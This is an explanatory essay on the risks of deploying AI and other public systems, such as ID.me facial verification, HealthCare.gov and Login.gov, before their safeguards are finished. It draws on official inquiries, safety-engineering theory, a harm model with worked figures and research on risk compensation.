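# Risks of deploying AI and other public systems before their safeguards are finished

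## What a partly built safeguard is

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect or remedy harm from a system. Benefits agencies, hospitals and online platforms attach safeguards to the software they use, such as human review of rejected applications or checks against official records. Many of these systems go live before their safeguards are ready. A partly built safeguard is one that is officially in force while some of the staff, software, data links or records it needs are still missing. The problem is older than AI, and much of the evidence comes from systems without AI. It matters for AI because governments now let AI shape decisions about people's benefits and rights, and the rules for doing so rely on safeguards such as human review and appeal.

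### An invented case

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. Its software compares each applicant's selfie with the photo on an identity document, and it fails to match about 1,000 of them. Many of those applicants are who they claim to be but have an old photo or a poor phone camera. Under the office's manual, anyone who fails gets a video call, in which a staff member looks at the person and the documents and decides. But the office has hired only enough staff for 300 calls a month.

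The software does identity proofing, which means checking that people are who they say they are before giving them access or benefits. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, formally describes a process in which an applicant provides evidence of identity to a service provider, which can then vouch for that identity at a stated level of assurance. The video call is a safeguard because it remedies the harm done when the software turns away a genuine applicant. It is also a fallback for people or cases that the main automated process cannot handle.

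A safeguard's supporting infrastructure is the staff, software, data links and records it needs to work. The call needs trained interviewers, a queue that holds each rejected case, and a link to the benefits file so that a "yes" on the call releases the money. The manual was written as if all this existed for 1,000 people a month. That makes it an assumed capability, meaning something a procedure relies on whether or not it exists. Coverage is the share of cases that a safeguard reaches, here 300 of the 1,000 people who need a call, or 30%.

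An audit log is the office's record of who or what took each action and when, kept so that someone can check it later. An auditor could use a good log to find the 700 people a month whom the software rejected and nobody called. They would otherwise look much the same as applicants who gave up or fraudsters who went away.

Something similar happened during the coronavirus pandemic, when at least 25 US state agencies hired ID.me, a company that verifies identities with facial recognition, to check people claiming unemployment benefits and other aid. Two committees of the US House of Representatives published their findings in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait Times* (2022). The automated check could not verify 10 to 15% of users, so ID.me sent them to video chats with its staff. In April 2021 the average wait for a chat was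 more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states with figures, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. These numbers come from ID.me's own data, which makes them more credible, though the committees' chairs were openly critical of the company. Federal News Network reported that ID.me had claimed to answer calls in far less time. In New Jersey the average wait was six minutes, which the committees attributed to the state also hiring a second company to verify people in person. One state is weak evidence for that, since New Jersey may have differed in other ways too.

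Requiring a fallback does not by itself prevent such queues. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, a set of slides on the current US standard, lists "exception handling" as mandatory for identity-proofing providers but leaves them flexibility in how they achieve it. A provider could meet such a requirement in its written procedures and still have too few people to answer calls.

### Four conditions that look alike from outside

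When an applicant gets no help, the system may have had no safeguard, a partly built one, a complete one that malfunctioned, or a complete one that somebody switched off. Which of these happened matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the system, even if it makes little difference to the applicant.

Many of the states that used ID.me had not arranged in-person verification, so this safeguard was absent rather than partly built. An applicant without a smartphone had one fewer way to verify their identity, but no procedure directed them to an in-person service that did not exist.

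HealthCare.gov, which involved no AI, opened with a partly built safeguard. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the site on October 1, 2013, for people in the US to buy private health insurance. The site checked applicants' details against federal records. If the records were missing or did not match what an applicant had entered, for instance on income or lawful presence in the country, the mismatch had to be resolved. *HealthCare.gov Case Study of CMS Management of the Federal Marketplace*, a later report by the inspector general of CMS's parent department (HHS OIG), found that CMS had postponed some work until after opening day, including the resolution of complex mismatches, so the site could detect these mismatches before it had the means to resolve them.

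During the same launch, the site's system for accounts and identities malfunctioned. It had received a full three-year authorisation to operate in March 2013, but it suffered outages on September 29, two days before the site opened. An authorisation does not prove that a system is complete, but the agency had built and approved this one before it failed.

ID.me switched off a safeguard when it stopped letting users book appointments for video chats. According to documents that the committees obtained, it did so because appointments were "hindering efficiency". The booking option had not broken, and the company could have restored it.

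Engineers can repair a safeguard that malfunctions, and a manager can turn a disabled one back on. A partly built safeguard has no working version to restore, so somebody has to finish it or rewrite the procedures that rely on it. When a safeguard is plainly missing, people at least have reason to look for another route. A missing safeguard can also be added later. Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition* describes how Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, added a face check for remote users to reach a higher assurance level and kept its older methods.

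When a safeguard cannot keep up with demand, it can be hard to tell whether it is partly built or malfunctioning. The invented office's safeguard was partly built because the office opened with less capacity than its own plan required. If it had hired for 1,000 calls a month and a local factory closure had brought 5,000, the safeguard would have been complete but under unusual load. ID.me's queues could fit either description. More than 22 million Americans lost their jobs in the crisis, and waiting times alone do not show how many calls the company had staffed for.

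### Pilots with openly limited safeguards

A pilot with deliberately limited safeguards is harder to classify. US federal rules allow such pilots. In memorandum M-25-21 (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They include testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and timely human review for the people affected. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and software that controls access to benefits is presumed to qualify. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

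Pilots are conditionally exempt from the minimum practices, though the agency must still apply them where practicable. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. The agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to list their pilots in the AI use inventories they submit to the White House.

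Suppose the invented office ran its software as a pilot for 500 volunteers, and told them that video calls were scarce and that anyone could apply at the counter instead. It would have no more interviewers than before, but its video call would no longer be a partly built safeguard, because the office would have changed its written procedures so that none relied on calls that cannot happen. An applicant in a hurry could go to the counter, and managers would know to look for rejected cases themselves instead of assuming that the procedures in the manual would catch them.

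Disclosing a safeguard's limits changes its status, but some of the risk remains because the software can still reject a genuine volunteer. How much disclosure helps also depends on who hears about the limits and what they can do with the knowledge. Certification by a chief AI officer informs the agency, but the words "when possible" allow pilots in which the people affected are neither told nor given a choice. Notice helps little if someone has no other way to claim. A pilot can also grow into the ordinary case, as happens once the office sends all 10,000 applicants through the software with the same few interviewers and the old manual.

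### Why launches run ahead of safeguards

One reason safeguards are left partly built is a fixed deadline. A 2025 law requires most US states to make Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, conditional for some adults on work, study or volunteering, starting on January 1, 2027. CMS acknowledges on its page about the rule, *Community Engagement*, that the rule "necessitates major system, policy, and operational changes". Geoff Mulvihill of the Associated Press reported in *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (ABC News, 2026) that some states had warned they would not be ready. An executive at a contractor that helps several states told Mulvihill that many were prepared, but that some were vulnerable because they relied on decades-old computer systems.

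Here the government kept the date but relaxed the consequences. On November 13, 2026, CMS announced that until June 30, 2027, states may assess people against the requirement without denying or ending anyone's coverage solely for failing it. This is rather like a disclosed pilot, because the checks run while states improve them and nobody has to lose insurance over a faulty check. States can choose whether to use the extra time. By late November about a dozen had said they would and Iowa had said it would not, so millions of recipients did not know when the requirement would start to affect them, ABC News reported.

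People can treat a launch date as binding even when no law requires it. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, but some of the people building HealthCare.gov believed it required the site to open on October 1, 2013. HHS OIG found no formal discussion of delay among CMS's leaders. Some officials feared that a late launch would help opponents in Congress repeal the programme, and the main contractor did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date. One official also gave a decent argument for going ahead, which was that "people needed insurance."

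Budgets and divisions within organisations can also leave safeguards unfinished. The team that builds a product often does not employ the people who will answer its calls or maintain its records. At HealthCare.gov, policy and technology staff were divided. Policy staff kept changing requirements well into 2013, which left less time for building and testing, while CMS's chief technology officer and chief information officer were outside the project. In Britain, the public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the *State of digital government review* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology department. Government Transformation's *Government's digital deficit revealed* lists the review's root causes, which include fragmented organisations and budgeting that favours new programmes over the upkeep of old systems. The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital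 Spend* likewise found that money for maintaining and improving services often falls short. Both reviews concern digital spending in general, but interviewers' wages and the upkeep of a data link are also running costs, so it seems likely that safeguards are underfunded in the same way.

Safeguards are probably the parts left unfinished mainly because a product can usually run without them. By August 2013 CMS knew that it could not finish HealthCare.gov on time, and it cut the site to the functions it considered necessary: accepting information, determining eligibility and letting people select a plan. A site needs a working form to receive applications, but it can still receive them without a way to resolve mismatches, and the unresolved ones accumulate unseen.

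Compare what happened when the agency ran into a shortage that would stop the site. On September 26 its technicians found that HealthCare.gov could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and within days a contractor had more than doubled the computing capacity, renting planes to bring in equipment. Security testing, which was also unfinished, got different treatment. CMS's chief information security officer raised concerns on September 24. Three days later the head of the agency signed an interim authorisation that let the site open and allowed six months to complete the tests. CMS was not indifferent to security, since the authorisation came with a plan for reducing the risks. But the rules offered a way to postpone the tests, and there was no way to postpone the servers. (The extra servers did not save the launch: users met outages from the first day.)

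### What different kinds of evidence can show

An official inquiry explains one failure in depth. For its study of HealthCare.gov, HHS OIG interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and reviewed thousands of documents, which revealed that staff had misread the deadline. Hospital incident reviews are similar but smaller in scale. Counts from registers, surveys and platforms' records show how common a gap is across many systems, but they seldom explain it, and they omit whatever the people supplying the data miss or leave out. The federal AI inventory, for example, excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Experiments isolate causes. If researchers vary only whether a check works and people then behave differently, the check caused the change, at least under the test conditions. AI companies' disclosures cover systems that outsiders cannot examine, but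 the company chooses what to disclose unless an outside reviewer gets access. Comparisons of launches that paused with launches that continued are the most directly relevant to deciding what to do, but they are hard to interpret because the two groups tend to differ in other ways. Theory can explain how a partly built safeguard might add risk, for instance by overloading a fallback, but not how often that happens.

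Inquiries need careful reading because governments mostly hold them after something has gone wrong. HHS OIG conducted 86 interviews about HealthCare.gov after its launch failed, and the House committees began to investigate ID.me after reports that claimants faced long delays. Launches that went well with equally thin safeguards rarely get this scrutiny, and neither do failures that nobody noticed. The record therefore cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, and it can make ordinary conditions look like causes. One official who worked on HealthCare.gov recalled a feeling that "it is always like this on major projects, with tight deadlines". If that was right, tight deadlines also preceded many launches that no inspector general studied, and finding one before a failure is little evidence of how dangerous it was. An inquiry provides stronger evidence when it traces each step from a function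 that the agency postponed to the delays that applicants then faced.

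## How an unfinished safeguard can add risk

A partly built safeguard can do more damage than no safeguard at all, because people act on the safeguard they think they have. Managers expand a service because the manual promises a remedy, and applicants wait for a call instead of looking for help elsewhere.

### Six failure modes

A fallback is overloaded when it receives more cases than it can handle. The invented benefits office rejects 1,000 applicants a month and has enough interviewers for 300 calls. If the other 700 join a queue, after six months 4,200 people are waiting, which is 14 months' work for the interviewers. The queue also creates more work, because people who have waited too long apply again or phone to ask what is happening, and answering them takes staff time away from interviews. Long waits like those on ID.me's video line can start this way.

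A manager with such a queue may be tempted to approve people without a call. That leads to unchecked acceptance, in which cases pass because the check meant to stop them is not working. It can also happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose the office's software checks a government database to see whether an applicant has died, and treats no reply as a "no". Until somebody builds the link to the database, every applicant passes. Fraudsters who discover this will apply in greater numbers, so the office will lose more than its past fraud rate suggests.

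The manager could instead refuse everyone who has not had a call within 60 days. With too few interviewers, a failed match then becomes a refusal. This leads to wrongful exclusion, where an office refuses entitled people because they cannot complete a check. It mostly affects people with old photos and poor cameras, who may also be least able to contest a refusal.

In a silent loss, a case disappears without an alert. For example, the software marks an applicant as "referred" and drops the case from its list, but the case never reaches the interviewers because the link between the two systems is unfinished. The first team has recorded a successful referral, and the interviewers don't know the case exists. Only the applicant could notice, but they have probably heard that the office is slow and may assume the delay is normal.

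Sometimes people discover a harm but cannot trace its cause because nobody kept the necessary records. Suppose an applicant complains that the software misread a passport, and the office kept the result but not the image or the software version. The office cannot settle the complaint or find other applicants affected by the same fault. Unlike a backlog, this problem cannot be fixed later by adding staff, because they cannot recreate the missing records.

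False assurance occurs when people take more risk because they mistakenly believe a safeguard works. For example, a director agrees to close an office's public counters after reading in the manual that anyone the software rejects gets a video call. More people then depend on the video call, and those it fails can no longer go to a counter. This can happen without anyone lying to the director. False assurance therefore tends to make the other failures worse.

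### A model of the harm

A short formula shows how this can leave people worse off than having no safeguard. All the figures in the worked examples are invented.

expected harm = N × h × (1 − cd)

N is the number of cases, h is the average harm per case without any protection, and c is coverage. Effectiveness, d, is the share of harm the safeguard prevents in the cases it reaches. The share of all harm the safeguard prevents is c × d.

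Suppose an agency plans for coverage of 0.95 and effectiveness of 0.9. Then cd is 0.855, and 14.5% of the harm remains. The agency might reason that it can now serve many more people. To find how many, let G be the factor by which the service grows. Before the growth and without the safeguard, the harm is N × h. Afterwards it is G × N × h × (1 − cd). If the two are equal, N and h cancel out, and the break-even growth is

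G = 1/(1 − cd)

With the planned figures, this is 1/0.145, or about 6.9, so the service could grow about 6.9-fold without causing more total harm than it did at its original size with no safeguard.

But suppose the agency has grown that much and coverage is actually 0.5, because half the supporting infrastructure is missing. Then 55% of the harm remains, and the total is 6.9 × 0.55, or about 3.8 times the original harm. If the agency had known it had no safeguard and stayed small, it would have caused about a quarter as much harm. The table keeps effectiveness at 0.9 and varies only coverage.

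| Real coverage | Harm that remains per case | Break-even growth | Total harm after 6.9-fold growth (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14.5% | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 55% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 6.9 |

Small shortfalls matter most when an agency has planned for a very good safeguard. If coverage falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the total harm rises by almost a third.

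The formula measures harm but not benefits. At a coverage of 0.5, harm per case is still 45% lower than it would be with no safeguard, and total harm is higher only because there are more cases. Whether the expansion was a mistake depends on what the additional people would have had otherwise. It has probably hurt them if a clerk would have checked their documents properly, but it may have helped them, despite the errors, if they would have had no service at all.

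The formula also assumes that the cases a safeguard misses are no worse than the ones it reaches, which is often too optimistic. People without a smartphone may be harder to reach by video and more dependent on the money. If the unreached half stand to suffer twice as much harm as the reached half, the remaining harm is 70% rather than 55%.

Coverage can also fall as a service grows, because interviewers can make only so many calls. If they can handle K cases, coverage is K/N once N is larger than K, and the formula becomes h × (N − dK). Every further case then adds the full harm h. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases and staff for 950. If it grows to 6,900 cases without hiring anyone, its harm is about six times the original, even though the safeguard worked as planned on the first day. Its break-even point is only 1,855 cases. The 6.9-fold figure applies only if the agency adds interviewers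 as fast as it adds applicants.

### Queues and shared parts

An overloaded fallback gets worse over time even if demand stays level. Suppose software refers 1,200 cases a day to a team that can handle 800. The queue grows by 400 a day, so after 30 days it holds 12,000 cases. At 800 cases a day, the team would take about 15 days to reach a case referred on day 30. A report of the month's average wait would show about half that, because people who joined the queue earlier waited less.

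Hiring enough staff to match demand stops the backlog from growing but does not clear it. If the team's capacity rises to 1,200 cases a day, the queue still holds 12,000 cases, and each new applicant waits ten days. To clear it in another 30 days, the team would have to handle 1,600 a day. An agency that opens with too few people therefore later needs more staff than it would have needed at the start.

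Organisations often add a second safeguard in case the first one misses something. If two checks each miss 10% of bad cases, and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But suppose both checks rely on the same audit log, and the log covers only 60% of bad cases. Both checks then miss the other 40%, plus 1% of the cases the log does cover, for a total of 40.6% of all bad cases.

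Testing each check separately would not reveal that the two miss many of the same cases. Each misses 46% of bad cases, so someone who assumed their misses were independent would expect both to miss about 21%. They actually both miss 40.6%, almost twice as many. Adding a third check that read the same log could reduce this only to just above 40%, whereas extending the log would help every check.

Nancy Leveson (2015) gives a real example from outside AI in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had redundant means of stopping a blowout, but a single cause could disable them all. Many people in the industry believed that blowout preventers never failed, even though they had contributed to several earlier accidents.

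### Where the gaps come from

The model assumes a shortfall in coverage. Four bodies of work on safety and public administration, none originally about AI, help explain how such shortfalls arise and why they can last.

James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error with an immediate effect, made by someone at the front line, such as a pilot or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision, usually by a designer or manager, whose damage can stay hidden until a local event triggers it. Reason cited an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them.

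In a later article, *Human error*, Reason (2000) called these hidden weaknesses latent conditions and compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Two checks that depend on the same incomplete log are worse than this picture suggests, because their holes always line up.

A partly built safeguard fits Reason's account of latent conditions well. The agency decides to open with enough staff for 300 calls before any applicant is rejected, and the harm appears only when people fail the match. Reason's most useful point for an agency is that it can find latent conditions before anyone gets hurt, though it can seldom predict the exact error that will trigger them. Reason also explained why managers may not look. Spending on output brings quick, clear results, while the result of spending on safety is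 mostly that accidents do not happen. When safety records are bad, managers may blame careless operators and defend themselves by listing the safety devices they have installed. That list could easily include a video call, even if most applicants never get one.

Almost any accident has some earlier decision behind it, and the concept of latent failures does not help prevent accidents if investigators can identify those failures only afterwards. Reason acknowledged this weakness, calling the metaphor "far from being a workable theory", and wanted indicators that could be measured in advance.

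Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed finding such indicators by writing down the assumptions that a safety design depends on and watching for any that are false or becoming false. Her list of causes of accidents includes controls that designers "assumed would exist during operations" but that nobody properly implemented or used, which closely matches a partly built safeguard. For each assumption, an organisation records how and when it will check it and what it will do if the assumption fails. The invented office would write down its assumption that interviewers can make 1,000 calls a month. It would compare completed calls with rejections every week and stop sending new applicants through the software if the two numbers diverge.

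Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during a system's life, rather than how likely it is to fail. She has good reason to distrust probability estimates. The assumed rate of battery problems on Boeing's 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. A planned coverage of 0.95 may be no more reliable if it comes from a staffing plan that nobody has carried out.

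Leveson's account of a 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how several such assumptions can fail together. The system for keeping aircraft apart depended on having two controllers on duty, but the Swiss control centre had not kept to this at night for some time. It also depended on airlines training pilots to obey the onboard collision-avoidance device if its instructions conflicted with a controller's. The airline involved had long failed to do so, and apparently nobody was checking. That night, maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible conflict warning. Leveson argues that the controller, who thought the alarm was working, could have adjusted if he had known, though we cannot be sure that he would have prevented the crash.

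Monitoring does not help unless someone acts on the results. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, an audit found that many of the plant's safety devices were inadequate or did not work, and the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them. Collecting more figures does not solve the problem either. Leveson notes that NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month before it lost the Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. Her method is more selective, but she mostly illustrates it with accidents that investigators had already explained, where the crucial assumption is much easier to pick out than in a new system with hundreds of assumptions. Leveson (2026) has since argued in *Safety-III* that the same general approach could reduce harm in healthcare.

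Richard Heeks, who studies information systems in developing countries, offers a guide to where false assumptions are likely to be. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, argued that a project's chance of success depends on the gap between what its design assumes and what is really there. He compares the two in seven areas:

- information
- technology
- work processes
- objectives and values
- staffing and skills
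- management systems and structures
- other resources, mainly time and money

One of his cases is a scientific information system for a fisheries ministry in East Africa. Its design wrongly assumed both that the ministry had structures for making strategic decisions and that officials wanted formal data to support them. The system produced its information, but the decision makers ignored it. An engineer testing only the software might have found nothing wrong. Similarly, the matching software and the video link in the invented office could both pass every technical test while the staffing gap remained.

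Heeks does not recommend closing the gap completely, since a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing. A more ambitious design may bring larger benefits but is also more likely to fail. This suggests that an agency need not wait until every part of a system is perfect, and can instead ask how large a gap the people affected can safely bear. A gap in a website's layout is much easier to bear than one in the appeals process.

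The evidence behind the model is modest. Of 11 African e-government projects in one of Heeks's own surveys, two failed totally and nine failed partially, but Heeks acknowledged that the evidence on failure rates was weak. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks also attributed failure to oversized gaps. An analyst who already knows that a project failed will probably find a gap somewhere, so looking for gaps before the outcome is settled is a better test. *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, by Lessa, Negash and Belachew, applied the model to a land records system in an Ethiopian city while the project was under way. The system had made records quicker to retrieve, but it was only partly in place, and public servants sometimes bypassed it for personal gain.

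In *Looking Like a State*, development researchers Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) ask why so many years of development work left some governments with so little ability to carry out policy. One reason they give is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of a successful institution and so hides that its own does not function. The other is premature load bearing, which means routinely placing unrealistic expectations on a new system. They argue that premature load bearing undermines local learning and political support for the reform.

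Premature load bearing can damage the safeguard itself, an effect the harm formula leaves out. Interviewers with more calls than they can handle may shorten each one, which lowers effectiveness, and experienced interviewers may leave, which lowers capacity. Staff also learn that the manual does not describe what happens, and may pay less attention the next time somebody changes it. An agency that planned to finish its safeguard after launch could then find the job harder than it would have been before. However, Pritchett and his colleagues were writing about whole governments over many years, and a single office may recover from a bad first month once it hires more people.

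### Is some protection better than none?

Even a small amount of coverage, such as 300 calls a month, still helps if the number of cases and people's behaviour stay the same, because N × h × (1 − cd) can never be more than N × h. If everyone also knows about the gap, managers can limit the number of cases, and people whom the safeguard cannot reach can try something else. An agency in that position should usually keep its partial safeguard and improve it.

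The argument weakens as those conditions fail. An agency that knows its coverage is 0.5 would allow growth of no more than about 1.8-fold, while one that believes its coverage is 0.95 might allow 6.9-fold. The effects of more cases and riskier behaviour also multiply. At a coverage of 0.5, a 40% rise in cases combined with a 30% rise in harm per case is enough to cancel the safeguard's entire benefit.

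The objection also assumes that the safeguard itself does no harm, which is false when it wrongly excludes people. Let w be the average harm per case that the safeguard causes, for instance by delaying or refusing genuine claims. The expected harm is then N × (h × (1 − cd) + w). If w is a tenth of h, the agency with planned coverage of 0.95 can grow only 4.1-fold before it reaches break-even, instead of 6.9-fold. If w is greater than h × cd, people would be better off without the safeguard even if nobody changed their behaviour.

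Disclosing a gap can also cause harm. An office that announced its fraud check was not working could expect more fraud. The managers who decide how fast to expand need to know about such a gap, but the public may not need to. There is much less reason to keep a missing appeal route or a long queue secret, because the people who would use that information are mostly the ones the safeguard is supposed to protect.

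Male circumcision is a well-studied example of a partial safeguard in medicine because it lowers men's risk of catching HIV but does not remove it. According to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, a review of mathematical models, randomised trials found little or no increase in risky behaviour among circumcised men, though intensive health education during the trials may have helped. In the models, extra risk-taking by circumcised men and their partners made little difference to the population-wide benefit, but the benefit shrank substantially if uncircumcised men and their partners also took more risks. Some women could also face a higher risk, even as infections fell overall, if they wrongly believed that a circumcised partner must be HIV-negative. Circumcision was still worthwhile in these models, and the main danger came from people relying on protection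 they did not have.

### Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

People may take more risks when they feel protected, an effect researchers call risk compensation and have debated for half a century. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that US car safety standards had brought no overall benefit, arguing that drivers in safer cars drive more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs that prevent HIV, states that his results have since been proven wrong. People have nevertheless continued to use the theory to argue against safety measures, including bicycle helmet laws.

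The best-known experiment supporting the idea that safety equipment can make people take more risks is in Gamble and Walker (2016), *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They told 80 people they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, according to the University of Bath's *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*. Half wore the supposed eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and half on a baseball cap. Participants then pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. Those in helmets took more risks, although a helmet could not protect them from losing the money.

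Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, ran a similar experiment with 40 people and did not find generally riskier behaviour. The helmet wearers chose the riskier of two gambles about half the time, however risky the alternative was, and their brain activity suggested less control over their choices. The researchers used a different game from the earlier experiment, and with 20 people in each group they could have missed a modest effect.

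Most studies of actual cycling do not support the theory of risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support it, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and one was the balloon experiment. The 18 are less decisive than their number suggests, because many only compared people who wear helmets with people who do not, and cautious people may be more likely to wear one. The best evidence in the review comes from the three studies that measured the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of them supported risk compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, also cites mixed findings on other road safety measures.

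During the pandemic, many researchers studied whether people in masks became careless about other precautions. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments people kept less distance from someone in a mask, whereas in five of six field experiments they kept as much distance or more. The laboratory results may not mean that masks made people bolder. In one experiment with a baseline, people kept their normal distance from someone in a mask and moved further away from someone without one.

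Studies of COVID testing also disagreed. In a survey at two US universities, students who took more tests also went to more risky events, particularly if they thought testing reduced their own risk. That could be risk compensation, or sociable students may have had more reason to get tested. A randomised trial of antibody tests, which can better distinguish between these explanations, found no significant change in protective behaviour.

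On this evidence, it would be wrong to assume that every safeguard makes people reckless, or to withhold a good one for that reason. But people know whether they are wearing a helmet or mask, while they may not know that a safeguard is only partly built. The director who closes the public counters does not know that most rejected applicants never get a call, so a wrong coverage figure can lead to that decision even if the director has no appetite for risk. Experiments on people who review AI output are closer to this situation, because the reviewers have to judge how far to rely on a system whose errors they may not see.

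## Official inquiries into e-government launches

Investigators have documented partly built safeguards in detail in four systems. The three American systems are HealthCare.gov's checks on applicants, the government sign-in service Login.gov, and the identity company ID.me. The fourth is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. The operators have since changed all four. At the time, only ID.me relied on AI for its main check, which used facial recognition. Login.gov lacked a step that it later added using automated face matching. HealthCare.gov's checks and Horizon involved no AI.

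### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov checked applicants' details against federal records. It flagged an inconsistency when it could not confirm a detail, or when the detail differed from the record enough to affect whether the applicant qualified. The procedure relied on staff being able to resolve these inconsistencies. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Data Inadequacies Undermine CMS's Oversight of the Inconsistency Resolution Process* (2017), the rules required CMS to contact the applicant, who generally had 90 days to send documents. In the meantime, the applicant could take out insurance and receive financial help. If no documents came, CMS would decide from the official records, which could mean ending the insurance or cutting the help.

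An inconsistency does not prove that someone is ineligible. A person who has changed jobs may truthfully report an income that differs from last year's tax records, and sometimes there is no record to compare. For example, CMS could check information about employer insurance only against the federal government's personnel data, which was no use for anyone who worked elsewhere.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Marketplaces Faced Early Challenges Resolving Inconsistencies With Applicant Data*, published in June 2014, CMS could not resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million inconsistencies because its eligibility system was not fully operational. CMS and the 15 states that ran their own insurance marketplaces all had written policies for resolving inconsistencies. Seven of those states reported that they resolved them without delay, while four could not resolve them. The state results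 were self-reported, and each state marketplace served one state while CMS served 36. Still, the results from the seven states suggest that it was possible to resolve inconsistencies under the same law and deadline.

At first the gap mostly helped applicants, because they could stay insured while an inconsistency was unresolved. But the government could not be sure that the people it was subsidising qualified. The tax agency later compared advance tax credits with what each person was entitled to, so a mistake that nobody caught in 2014 could still affect an applicant's tax return.

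For the 2017 study, the inspectors re-examined the same enrolment period and found that CMS could not say how many people had inconsistencies. This was partly because applicants did not have to give a Social Security number, and in thousands of cases people with different Social Security numbers shared a membership number. Many people had also applied several times because the site kept failing. Each application got its own number, which created extra work for a safeguard that already could not handle its load. The inspectors gave the example of a Jane Doe who applied twice by phone and once online. CMS would treat her one income mismatch as three, work on each separately and send her three letters. If she answered one letter, the other two cases stayed open.

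CMS needed four attempts, the last in February 2016, to give the inspectors usable data. They then analysed about 2.2 million inconsistencies belonging to people who had enrolled. CMS appeared to have resolved 40% and closed another 2% for lack of documents, and the remaining 58% were still open. A 2015 audit had found that CMS was extending deadlines indefinitely for people who had made some effort to comply, and accepting irrelevant documents. That looks like acceptance without checking, but these figures do not show how many of the people were ineligible. Federal investigators tested the checks more directly by sending undercover applications to the site.

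CMS agreed with the recommendations in both reports. In 2014 it said staff were resolving inconsistencies by hand until an automated system was ready. By January 2017 it had acknowledged the problems with its early data and said it could now track inconsistencies by type and by person. It had also changed the site so that an account could not have several application numbers for the same year. The HHS Office of Inspector General had not independently tested whether CMS could now resolve every type of inconsistency.

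### Login.gov

Agencies that used Login.gov paid for an identity check that it did not perform. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other US agencies, launched Login.gov in 2017. In agreements signed between September 2018 and January 2022, GSA claimed that the service met or was consistent with a federal standard for identity proofing, Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2). Agencies had good reason to want this, because in May 2019 OMB told them to follow the NIST guidelines that define the standard and to use shared services where available. GSA's inspector general told Congress in *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov* (Ochoa, 2023) that the service had never met IAL2.

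IAL2 requires either a person to compare the applicant with the photo on their identity document or software to match that photo to a selfie. Login.gov did neither. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), an audit for Congress, reports that Login.gov's contractors used software to check that the document looked genuine, that the details belonged to one person and matched state licensing records, and that the applicant had a phone in that name. These checks can establish that a certain John Smith exists and has a valid licence, but not that the applicant is John Smith, since a relative or a thief might have both his licence and his phone.

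Login.gov's security paperwork was also wrong. In 2019 GSA's chief information officer wrote, in the document authorising the service to operate, that it could validate users at identity assurance level 1 or 2. A customer agency that asked for evidence could have been shown that signed document.

Senior managers learned several times that Login.gov did not comply with IAL2, but they did not tell customers. In June 2021 the director of the responsible division announced internally that work on the face comparison would stop, citing concerns that facial recognition was discriminatory. GSA informed its customers more than seven months later, on February 3, 2022. In between, it applied to a federal modernisation fund with a proposal that said Login.gov complied with IAL2, and the fund's board awarded it just over $187 million. Ochoa also found that GSA had knowingly billed 22 agencies more than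 $10 million for services that included the supposed IAL2 checks. It kept billing for them after February 2022.

The fairness concern was reasonable, because a face check that works less well for some groups will wrongly exclude more of their members. But it does not explain the gap. Login.gov had been out of compliance for years before June 2021, and the notice to customers implied that it had complied until then. The standard also did not force GSA to choose between facial recognition and no comparison. GSA's *Login.gov continues to expand, offering new pathways to securely accessing government services* later listed two alternatives that would reach IAL2: a post office visit and a live video chat with a trained staff member.

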